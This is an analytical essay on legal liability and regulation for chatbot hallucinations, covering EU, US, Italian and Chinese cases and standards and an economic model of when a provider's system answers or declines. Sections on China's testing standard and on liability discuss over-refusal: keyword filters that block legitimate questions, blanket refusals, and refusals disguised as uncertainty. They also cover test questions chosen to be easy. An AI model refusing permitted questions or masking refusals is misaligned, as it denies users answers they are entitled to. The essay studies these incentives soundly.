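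Instead of excluding liability for false answers, a provider can describe its service as a text generator whose output may be false. Judges may not review the fairness of terms that define the main subject of the contract, as long as the wording is plain and intelligible. The description is likely to work better for a general assistant than for an app called a medical adviser. Under a 2019 directive on digital services, a provider whose service falls short of what consumers normally expect is excused only if it specifically informed the consumer of the shortcoming and the consumer expressly and separately accepted it when making the contract. A banner under the chat window does not meet that test. However, the directive leaves damages to national law, and its own remedies, such as repair or a lower price, are of little use to someone using a free chatbot.

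American courts enforce exclusion clauses more readily if the user had clear notice and agreed, though many refuse to excuse gross negligence. China's Civil Code voids clauses that exclude liability for personal injury, or for property loss caused intentionally or by gross negligence. In both countries, liability is easiest to exclude when ordinary negligence causes only financial loss.

### The refund case with two different chatbots

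In the refund case, the customer asks the shop's own chatbot about returns before she buys the coat. She should win under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, because the shop put the chatbot there to answer such questions and 90 days is a believable return period. She would have to persuade the court that the longer period affected her decision to buy, or that she would otherwise have returned the coat within 30 days. She should then get her money back in exchange for the coat.

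In a contract claim, she would not have to prove negligence, because the question would be whether the 90 days formed part of the contract. In 2012, in a dispute over an online flight booking, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration made through an automated system means what a human recipient could reasonably take it to mean, not how the software would interpret it. The shop's best defence would be the checkout page. If it stated the 30-day limit next to the button she clicked, she had two conflicting statements in front of her and paid on the later one. A link to the terms in small type would be much less persuasive.

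The outcome can also depend on when she asked. Suppose she first asked the chatbot after buying the coat. If she asked on day 10, the false answer made her miss the return deadline, so she still has a loss. If she asked on day 45, the 30 days had already passed and the answer caused her no loss. She could only try to enforce it as a new promise, for which she had given nothing in return. A promise of 900 days would probably fail whenever she asked, for much the same reason as the 100,000 yuan offer in Hangzhou.

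Now suppose she asked a general assistant with no connection to the shop and got the same answer of 90 days. She would probably lose in all three jurisdictions. The shop is not liable because it made no statement. The assistant's provider had no business relationship with her over the coat, and she knew that the shop's rules were on its website. Because her loss is purely economic, she has no claim under the EU's product rules, and a Chinese court would apply the same duties under which Mr Liang's claim failed. In the United States, negligent misrepresentation mostly protects a limited group of people whom the speaker means to guide in their transactions, and the users of a general assistant are hardly a limited group.

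The difference comes more from the chatbots' roles than from their technology, since the same model may run both. If an assistant recommends the coat and takes the payment, and its provider earns a commission, the provider's position is much closer to the shop's. It would then be harder for the provider to argue that users should check elsewhere.

In the first version the shop is liable, although it probably cannot change the model. The shop can try to recover the money from its supplier, but the supplier's terms may exclude that claim. The EU's 1993 directive does not help the shop, because it protects only consumers. The shop can still take steps to prevent errors, such as restricting the chatbot to quoting its actual return policy.

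### Italy's cases over hallucination warnings

The Italian competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law, and it can act before anyone has suffered a loss. In April 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for telling users too little about hallucinations. The theory, as set out by the communications regulator AGCOM (2025), is that choosing one chatbot over its competitors is a commercial decision, and users who lack a proper warning make it believing, mistakenly, that they can fully rely on the answers.

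DeepSeek displayed a warning under the input box that the content was AI-generated and "for reference only", and a similar one inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine. Both were in English, even when the user wrote in Italian. DeepSeek argued that the warnings were sufficient and that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations.

AGCM (2025), the authority's decision of 16 December, closed the case without finding an infringement, in exchange for binding commitments. DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent Italian notice under the input box and on the sign-up page, telling users always to check the answers because they may contain inaccuracies. The authority found this clearer than the old wording, partly because of the word "always". DeepSeek (2025), the company's list of commitments, also includes a separate notice at the end of answers on medical, legal or financial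 subjects. The company promised to translate its terms into Italian. If it breaks the commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, penalising invented answers during later training, and favouring authoritative sources when the system searches the web. The authority welcomed this but considered the warnings enough to resolve its complaint. The commitment sets no target hallucination rate, so it would be difficult to show that DeepSeek had broken it.

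The Italian regulator AGCOM regarded DeepSeek as an AI search engine and therefore an intermediary under the Digital Services Act. Another Italian regulator, AGCM, replied that DeepSeek searches the web only when the user selects that function and the question calls for it. AGCM staff typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google listed results for a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek generated a reply and asked how the user was. AGCM added that an online search engine must be an intermediary service, and that nobody had shown DeepSeek to be one. If other authorities agree with AGCM, chatbot providers will find it harder to claim the Act's safe harbour.

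The French company Mistral, which makes the assistant Le Chat, argued more boldly to the authority that it is common knowledge that AI systems hallucinate. The authority again accepted commitments without ruling on the argument (AGCM, 2026). Mistral added a permanent notice and new terms telling users not to treat its output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) announced on 30 April that both cases had ended, along with a third against the chatbot service NOVA AI. NOVA AI agreed to explain that it only offers access to other companies' chatbots and does not process their answers.

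The law firm ADVANT Nctm concludes in *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026) that how a company communicates the risk of error matters, not just the fact that its system can err. When a company commits to terms that satisfy a consumer authority, those terms also give it written evidence that a user should not have relied on an answer, so stronger warnings may leave users better informed but with weaker claims.

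### A claimed error rate in Texas

A company that advertises its AI system's accuracy invites reliance instead of warning against it. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' condition and treatment for staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product.

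In a press release of 18 September, the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced a settlement and said the state's investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to ensure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them, but the case ended without the public learning the real rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company denied wrongdoing and that the settlement was not financial.

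Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Such a claim also depends on who decides which errors are severe.

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Commission said the detector was 53% accurate on general text. The action compensated no one, but it gives providers a reason to measure accuracy before they advertise it. A provider that publishes no figure avoids this risk, so such enforcement makes published figures more accurate but not necessarily more common.

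### A notice on every page, or a warning on one answer

A permanent notice usefully tells a new user that the system makes mistakes, but because it appears beside every answer, right or wrong, it cannot help anyone decide which answer to check. A warning that appears more often on wrong answers can, and how much it helps depends on how well it separates wrong answers from right ones. The table shows this with a rough calculation that assumes one answer in ten is wrong. The middle row uses the rates at which hedges appeared in the experiments in *Wrong with Confidence*, and the last row describes a hypothetical, much better detector.

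| Warning | Appears on wrong answers | Appears on right answers | Chance that an answer with it is wrong | Chance that an answer without it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent notice | 100% | 100% | 10% | no such answers |
| Hedges at the observed rates | 25% | 11% | 20% | 9% |
| Good detector | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |

The permanent notice does not help the user judge which answers are likely to be wrong. Answers that contain hedges are twice as likely to be wrong, but three-quarters of the wrong answers contain no hedge. Only the good detector would let her concentrate her checking on a few answers.

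DeepSeek's notice on medical, legal and financial answers falls somewhere in between. It is triggered by the subject rather than by doubt about the particular answer, so it appears with both correct and incorrect doses. In the dose case, it reminds the parent that a mistake could be serious, which may be enough to make them read the leaflet. It would not appear when a chatbot invents a college campus, because that is not one of the three subjects.

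The law currently gives providers little reason to attach warnings to specific doubtful answers, although these are better than a permanent notice. A permanent notice costs little, satisfied the Italian authority as part of a package of measures, and lets the provider argue that users should have doubted every answer. Warnings on specific answers take research and computing power, and they create evidence that could be used against the provider. If a system marked an accusation as unreliable and displayed it anyway, the person accused could argue that the provider had reason to know it was probably false. Users could also argue that an answer without a warning implied that they could trust it.

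Courts could change this by giving the two kinds of warning different weight. A judge might hold that a permanent notice alone does not make it unreasonable to rely on a specific and plausible answer, as the customer did with the 90 days, but that a clear warning attached to the answer usually does. The provider would then gain a defence only for errors that its system had detected and disclosed. Because the provider might respond by marking nearly every answer as doubtful, the judge would also have to ask how often the warning appears on correct answers.

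## Accuracy duties set by regulators, and China's limit on refusals

Regulators can set accuracy requirements before a chatbot has answered anyone, while a court considers its errors and warnings only after someone sues. China has had such requirements since 2023 for generative AI services open to the public, and its testing standard also limits how often a chatbot may refuse to answer. The EU's AI Act requires accuracy from a narrower group of systems and does not limit refusals.

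### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of what became the Interim Measures. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate" and required providers to take measures against false information. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

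Seven government bodies issued the final version that July, and it took effect on 15 August. Article 4(5) requires providers to take "effective measures", based on the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, AGORA translation). Cheng Xiao describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of conduct. An invented campus would have breached the draft by itself, but under the final text a regulator has to show that the provider did too little to prevent such errors.

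Other changes favoured providers. The draft banned "false information", while the final text bans "fake and harmful information", which probably does not cover a wrong campus address. Under the draft, a provider that learned of any content breaching the rules would have had to filter it and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to prevent a recurrence. Because the draft required content to be accurate, this duty would have covered ordinary mistakes. Article 14 of the final version applies only to illegal content and sets no deadline.

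The final version also dropped the draft's fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Regulators instead apply the penalties in other laws. Where those laws have no relevant provision, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that the final version was more tolerant of immature services and put more emphasis on innovation.

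No developer can guarantee that a language model's output is true, so a provider could have complied with the draft's literal wording only by declining a large share of questions. The softer duty lets chatbots answer them, but it is also much harder to breach.

Article 9 of the final version, like the draft, makes providers responsible as producers of content, which supports Cheng's view that an AI system's output is the provider's own act. The Supreme People's Court's notice rule can coexist with Article 9 because the Court's rule concerns compensation, while Article 9 concerns a provider's obligations to the state. A regulator could therefore act against a provider over a false accusation before the victim has any claim for damages under the notice rule.

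### Filing before launch

The draft would have required every provider to submit a security assessment before offering a generative AI product to the public. Article 17 of the final version requires one only from providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes the large general-purpose chatbots. These providers must also file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

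In February 2024 the national standards committee TC260 issued TC260-003, which sets out how to do the assessment. According to the translation in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a provider may test its own system or hire an outside assessor. If it tests its own system, the company's legal representative and the managers in charge of the safety and legal assessments must sign the report, which goes to the regulator with the filing. A provider that builds on another company's model, as the app company did in the dose case, must choose one that has completed filing.

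The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 built on this document and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding as a regulation is, but it supports the filing process. Some of the companies that have to take its tests, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped to draft it. In a note to its translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts whether regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

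The content of these tests also matters in court, because the Hangzhou judges counted the company's completed filing as evidence of care.

### What the tests contain

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or spreading "false and harmful information". Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of other people, including their reputation. The last two, inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply only to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information.

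Providers need three banks of test questions, which they have to update at least monthly.

| What the assessor checks | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses what it must refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it must not refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |
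| The provider works to improve accuracy | none | none | documents describe technical measures |

Both documents have the same 95% minimum and 5% maximum. The 2024 document included them in the requirements for the assessment, but the 2025 standard puts them in an appendix of reference methods. The standard's main text sets no percentage for refusals. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously intended to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Read literally, this is stricter than a 5% limit.

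The questions a model must refuse have to cover all 17 political and discrimination risks. The questions it must answer cover related subjects, including China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. For example, a chatbot might have to refuse to write a pamphlet calling for a region to secede, but explain how China governs its autonomous regions. These subjects suggest that the drafters expected providers to avoid anything close to a prohibited topic and wanted to prevent that.

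The provider of a specialised model may leave irrelevant subjects out of the questions the model must answer, but then has to include them among the questions it must refuse. A health app can therefore decline all questions about history, and is tested on whether it does. The standard thus encourages a blanket refusal, which does little harm if users can see what the app is for and may stop a narrow system from guessing about subjects its developers never tested.

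### A limit on refusals, not on errors

A general chatbot that declined every question would pass both the content test and the test of what it must refuse, because a polite refusal contains almost none of the 31 risks. It would fail the 5% limit on refusals, which addresses the problem that Kalai and colleagues identified in tests that count only errors.

The limit does not depend on whether the answers are right. A model may refuse at most 15 questions in a sample of 300, so a chatbot that answers all 300 and gets 60 wrong is within the limit, while one that answers 280 correctly and declines the other 20 because of low confidence exceeds it.

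The standard does not define a refusal, so it is unclear whether an assessor should count "I'm not certain" as one. If honest statements of uncertainty count, a developer close to the limit has a reason to train the model to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. If they don't count, a developer could disguise refusals as uncertainty. An assessor could detect such disguised refusals by asking the same model for facts it can demonstrably supply, since "I'm not certain" would then be a refusal.

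The limit on refusals probably puts modest pressure on chatbots to guess. The test questions concern widely known subjects, on which a good model seldom needs to abstain. Providers write the questions, so they can choose ones their chatbots handle well, as long as they cover the required subjects. Those subjects do not include obscure facts, such as the location of a small college's campus, on which models guess most. A chatbot can therefore abstain on such facts without affecting its result.

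For the same reason, the test would not detect Wenxin's refusal to answer questions about Li Xiaoliang, the Nanjing lawyer. The main text of the standard seems to prohibit this refusal, since a question about a lawyer's career is neither extreme nor an attempt to obtain illegal content. But providers do not have to include questions about private individuals in the test, and the Supreme People's Court's notice rule gives them a strong reason to block a person's name once that person complains.

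Testing for accuracy is much weaker. The standard requires providers to take technical measures to make answers fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors. Fitting mainstream perception is an imperfect substitute for truth, because a correct answer can contradict what most people believe. The assessor reads the provider's documents to check that such measures exist, but nobody has to measure how often the chatbot is wrong.

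Some errors can still count in the content test, but they are unlikely to make a provider fail. If a medical chatbot's question bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, including the minimum 20 on gross inaccuracy, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of those 20. Getting all ten wrong would create problems in 1% of the sample, and the test allows up to 10%. Errors in other answers would also count, but only if they were gross. An invented criminal conviction could count as damage to someone's reputation, a category that also has a minimum of 20 questions.

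The standard does more about accuracy during training. People who write or label example answers must have rules that guide them towards truthful and accurate ones, and reviewers must sample each batch. If they find inaccurate content, the batch must be relabelled. This may reduce errors the model would otherwise learn from its examples, but not those it makes when it guesses without information.

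### Why rules on prohibited content encourage refusal

The limit on refusals is weaker than the pressure on providers to refuse. Article 4(1) of the Measures prohibits a long list of political content, and the Hangzhou court treated the screening of illegal content as a provider's strictest duty. If a chatbot generates a forbidden answer, its provider may be ordered to suspend the service or may face police or criminal penalties. An unnecessary refusal may annoy the user, but it counts against the provider only if the chatbot refuses often on the test questions.

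The standard's screening requirements add to the pressure to refuse. Providers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and screen user input using keywords, classification models or other means. A keyword filter can't distinguish a historian's question about a banned movement from a recruitment leaflet for it. Under the 2024 document, providers also had to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set these thresholds.

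A model could meet both refusal targets even if most of the questions it refuses are legitimate. If one question in 100 is prohibited and the model just meets each target, then out of 10,000 questions it would correctly refuse 95 of the 100 prohibited ones and wrongly refuse 495 of the other 9,900. About five out of six refusals would be mistakes. The real share is probably lower, because most people ask about things like recipes and homework, which are far from any prohibited subject. The calculation is more realistic for someone who mainly asks about politics or religion.

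The category of "false and harmful information" connects these rules to hallucinations. Because it is in the political group, the standard requires test questions on this subject that a model must refuse. Refusal makes sense when a user asks for a fabricated disaster report. When a user asks whether a disaster really happened, an accurate answer would be useful, but a provider worried about rumours may find it safer not to answer.

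### Enforcement in 2026

On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration started a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists among its targets disinformation, violations of minors' rights, distorted versions of classic literature, and muddled, low-grade content that officials call "digital swill". The regulator also planned to check whether models were registered as required, how providers reviewed safety and whether their training data was secure. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reports that this was the second such campaign in two years and that it had expanded to cover data poisoning, the planting of false material for AI systems to pick up.

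Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot (the English name for Wenxin) tightened their review of training data and output. The enforcement figures do not show whether chatbots became more accurate, and the regulator's published examples concerned impersonation with cloned faces and voices, and sexual or other material harmful to minors.

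Police cases mostly involve people who used AI to deceive. In August the Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of rumours about businesses. According to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), one man made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin, a video platform. Another falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. In June the internet regulator penalised accounts that had used AI to invent military information (Jiang, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*, 2026).

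In November the police published ten more cases. In one, a man surnamed Ma made a fake video of the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon collapsing as people fled. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that he wanted to attract followers and that police took criminal measures against him.

These cases concern disinformation. None of the published examples described here involves a company penalised because its chatbot invented a fact for an ordinary user. Enforcement therefore gives providers a reason to detect abusive users and prohibited content, but little reason to reduce hallucinations. To enforce Article 4(5), a regulator would also need evidence that a provider's measures were not "effective", and the filing tests don't produce error rates.

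### New Chinese legislation

China still has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added faster work on one to its legislative agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In early November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still planned to speed up the work and that no national AI statute existed.

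Chinese regulators issue narrow rules for particular technologies, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law put provisions on AI safety into a statute for the first time (Chambers). In July 2026 China introduced rules on AI ethics, AI agents and systems that imitate people (Zhao, *China's new AI rules*). The same month, the internet regulator published a draft law on cyberbullying that would cover abuse using AI (AsiaOne, *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, 2026).

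A draft that the National Data Administration published for comment in November 2026 could matter more to people harmed by false answers. Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见* (2026) reports that AI companies would have to take reasonable and necessary measures against prohibited content and violations of other people's rights, set up a complaints channel and handle problems promptly. A company could cite its compliance with the law and these measures as a factual basis for reducing or removing its liability.

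That would bring the Hangzhou court's approach of crediting a company for its safeguards into a national policy document, with the same weakness. As Yicai describes it, the draft mentions privacy, trade secrets and copyright, but not the accuracy of answers. The published wording only allows courts to consider the measures, so a judge could still find them inadequate.

### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

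The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems according to risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. China's testing standard does not require providers to state an accuracy figure.

The Act doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy, however. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and providers have considerable freedom over the metric until technical standards settle it. If a system answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 57 right, its provider can describe it as 95% accurate or as answering 57% of all questions correctly. Article 15 doesn't limit how often a system may decline to answer, so a provider could raise the first figure by having the system refuse difficult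 questions.

Most chatbots are outside Article 15. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. In the conviction case, a tool sold to employers for screening applicants would be high-risk, but a general search summary that an employer reads would not. The health app in the dose case would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed certification by an outside body. The AI Act itself gives victims no right to compensation, but in that case a breach of Article 15 could help the injured child by triggering the presumption of a defect under the new product liability rules.

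For ordinary chatbots, the main duty is transparency. Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark generated content in machine-readable form. Companies that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest generally have to disclose its origin, unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. China has had comparable labelling rules since September 2025. Readers cannot learn from either the European or the Chinese labels whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong. DeepSeek and Mistral promised the Italian authority notices that expressly advise users to check answers, which goes further than Article 50.

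Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, must document them, publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The app company in the dose case could use that information to learn whether the model is unreliable on children's doses, and would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Inventing a criminal conviction for one man would not normally count as a systemic risk, but regularly misstating voting rules before an election might.

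According to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, when the transparency duties and the powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect. A 2026 amendment moved the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including accuracy, to December 2027. The Commission's proposal for the amendment allowed until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, therefore, no provider has to meet Article 15. Once it applies, a breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

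Xu (2026), in *Regulating hallucination risks in large language models across their lifecycle*, a University of Glasgow thesis, finds that neither China nor the EU has rules aimed specifically at hallucinations. Xu considers the EU's approach broader and China's easier to put into practice. The refusal tests support the second point, since a company can run them in an afternoon and knows what result it needs. China's approach compares less well on accuracy, because the Measures and the standard require companies to make an effort but not to measure the result, while Article 15 will at least oblige some providers to publish a figure that a customer or court can check. The EU's data protection law already requires accuracy in statements about people, but it too sets no error rate.

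No federal or state law in the United States sets a general duty of accuracy for chatbots. The nearest equivalent is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires agencies that compile background reports on people to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". An ordinary search summary is unlikely to count as such a report.

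## How liability changes the choice between answering and declining

When courts and regulators raise the cost of a wrong answer, the provider can choose to make its system more accurate, have it abstain from doubtful questions, or impose a blanket refusal. Simple arithmetic helps predict which response a rule encourages.

### When answering pays

Suppose a system's answer is right with probability p. If it is right, the provider gains b, for example because the user keeps a subscription. If it is wrong, the provider expects to pay L, the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them, plus legal costs. Declining earns nothing and costs nothing. Answering earns the provider pb − (1 − p)L on average, so it is at least as profitable as declining when p is at least L/(b + L).

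The amounts that matter to society are the user's gain from a correct answer, B, and the harm a wrong answer does to the user or anyone else, H. By the same reasoning, the system should answer when p is at least H/(B + H).

| | Gain if right | Cost if wrong | Answer when p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Provider that pays for all the harm | 2 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Provider that seldom has to pay | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

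Suppose a right answer benefits society by 10 and earns the provider 2, while a wrong answer does 10 of harm and earns the provider nothing. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is then worth 4 to society on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). A provider that pays for all the harm would lose 1.6 on average by giving it (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10), so its system declines. A provider that expects to pay only 0.5 for each wrong answer gains 0.25 on average even from an answer with a 30% chance of being right (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5), although society loses 4 on average.

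The provider gains less than the user because most chatbots are free or charge a flat fee, so a very useful answer earns the provider no more than a trivial one. *Optimal Liability for Libel* (Bar-Gill and Hamdani, 2002) describes the same problem for newspapers. Competitors can repeat a newspaper's story, and everyone benefits if it deters corruption, whether or not they bought a copy. A publisher that pays for all the harm of its false stories but earns only part of the value of its true ones will publish too little. In the example above, the provider receives a fifth of the benefit, so expecting to pay 2, a fifth of the harm, would lead it to answer exactly when answering benefits society overall.

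The same arithmetic explains why tests reward language models for guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Errors carry no penalty, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Because developers compete on these tests, they have a reason to keep models that guess.

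Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target, t, in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With one point for a correct answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the system is more than t confident. The deduction is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) credits the underlying rule to Chow's work of 1970.

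Ideally the deduction would match the harm an error does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. Damages do depend on the actual harm, but the company pays them, often years later, so they affect the system only if the company turns them into training penalties. If a correct answer earns one point, a provider that gains 2 from a correct answer and pays 10 for a wrong one should deduct 5 points per error. A provider that expects to pay 0.5 should deduct a quarter of a point, which is close to what the tests do now.

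### Paying for better accuracy

A provider can also spend money to raise p. In the example, one extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.20 to society per question answered (1% of B + H), 0.12 to the provider that pays for all the harm, and 0.025 to the provider that expects to pay 0.5.

The payment that sets the right threshold for answering is therefore too low to encourage enough investment in accuracy. At an expected payment of 2, the provider answers the right questions but gains only 0.04 from the extra point of accuracy, a fifth of what society gains. An expected payment of 18 would make the provider value accuracy as much as society does, but its system would then decline every question on which its confidence was below 90%. Bar-Gill and Hamdani similarly prove that, in libel, no single level of damages leads a newspaper to make the right decisions about both checking and publishing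 a story.

Suppose a publisher receives a tip, 70% likely to be true, that a politician is having an affair. A $10,000 investigation has a 60% chance of establishing whether it is true, and a $20,000 investigation has an 80% chance. The more thorough investigation is worth the money only if the truth is worth more than $238,095 to the public. One solution is to vary the damages with how useful checking is. Where checking is worthwhile, damages should equal the public benefit of a true story, because the publisher will then pay for the check and follow its result. Where checking is not worthwhile, damages only need to lead the publisher to the right decision about whether to publish, and can be zero if the expected benefit outweighs the harm.

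By this reasoning, a search company should pay more for an accusation that it could have checked against the pages it linked to than for an error that no affordable check would have caught. But higher damages can't always produce an accurate answer. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right and a full check costs 1.5. The check would be worth its cost to society, but the provider expects to earn only 1.4 from answering correctly, so it won't pay for the check. Its system will answer unchecked if damages are low and decline if they are high.

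### Taking more care or answering less

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Even a careful taxi driver can cause some accidents, and more trips mean more accidents. Under a fault rule, he pays nothing for those accidents, so fares don't reflect them and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident, so he has a reason to drive carefully and to make only the trips that are worth their risk.

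The fault rule also fails to encourage precautions that a court cannot easily assess. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives research and development as an example. Shavell (2018) adds that strict liability should encourage every kind of care, including precautions that courts cannot police effectively. An AI provider can take many such precautions, such as choosing training data carefully or testing a new version for longer.

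For an AI provider, care determines how accurate each answer is, and the level of activity is the number of questions its system answers. Declining to answer can count as taking care or as reducing activity. A court could treat it as part of reasonable care by finding that a careful provider's system would have declined to name a campus it was unsure about. A court is much less likely to ask whether the provider should answer questions about campuses at all. A fault rule therefore seldom pushes providers towards blanket refusal, but it also does little to stop them from answering questions that no reasonable precaution makes safe.

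Shavell's taxi driver is paid for each trip, whereas an AI provider receives only part of the value of an answer. Strict liability is therefore more likely to make an AI provider answer too few questions than to make a taxi driver offer too few trips.

It also matters whether the victim is a customer. If diners knew how clean each restaurant was, Shavell argues, they would avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants would take care even without liability. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant cannot charge more for being cleaner, so it has no reason to take more care. The student in the campus case is like the diners who know only the average, because she can't see how often each chatbot invents places. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, reach the same conclusion with an economic model of AI systems. If users cannot observe a developer's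 investment in accuracy, the developer invests only when it is liable for the harm. The man in the conviction case has even less protection from the market, because he is not a customer.

### Why a provider might refuse a whole class of questions

A provider can decline selectively only if it can tell which answers are doubtful. Suppose a system gets 100 questions about court records and is right 95% of the time on half of them and 55% of the time on the rest. A provider that pays for all the harm will answer only if the system is at least 83% likely to be right. If it can tell the two halves apart, it answers the 50 easier questions and declines the others. If it can't, it knows only that the system is right 75% of the time on average, so it declines all 100, including the 50 the system answers well.

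Liability also determines whether a provider gains from learning to sort the questions. For the provider that pays for all the harm, sorting is worth 70, because it makes 50 answers profitable at 1.4 each. The provider that expects to pay 0.5 would answer all 100 questions anyway, so sorting is worth nothing to it. High liability can therefore lead a provider to decline every question at first, but also give it a reason to fund research that would let it answer some of them.

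It is uncertain how soon such research will succeed, because a system's confidence is an unreliable guide to its accuracy. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that systems using retrieval were more often right when they were more confident, but that many of their wrong answers still had a confidence above 80%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models answered almost everything even when the penalty was 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. When the researchers applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a very hard test, which shows that the stated confidence contained useful information that had not affected the models' decisions.

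Moon found that the wording of instructions affects abstention far more than the threshold they state. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate of 12 versions of small open models from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A provider worried about lawsuits could therefore make its system decline almost every question by adding one sentence to its instructions, so a high abstention rate does not show that the system is weighing risks.

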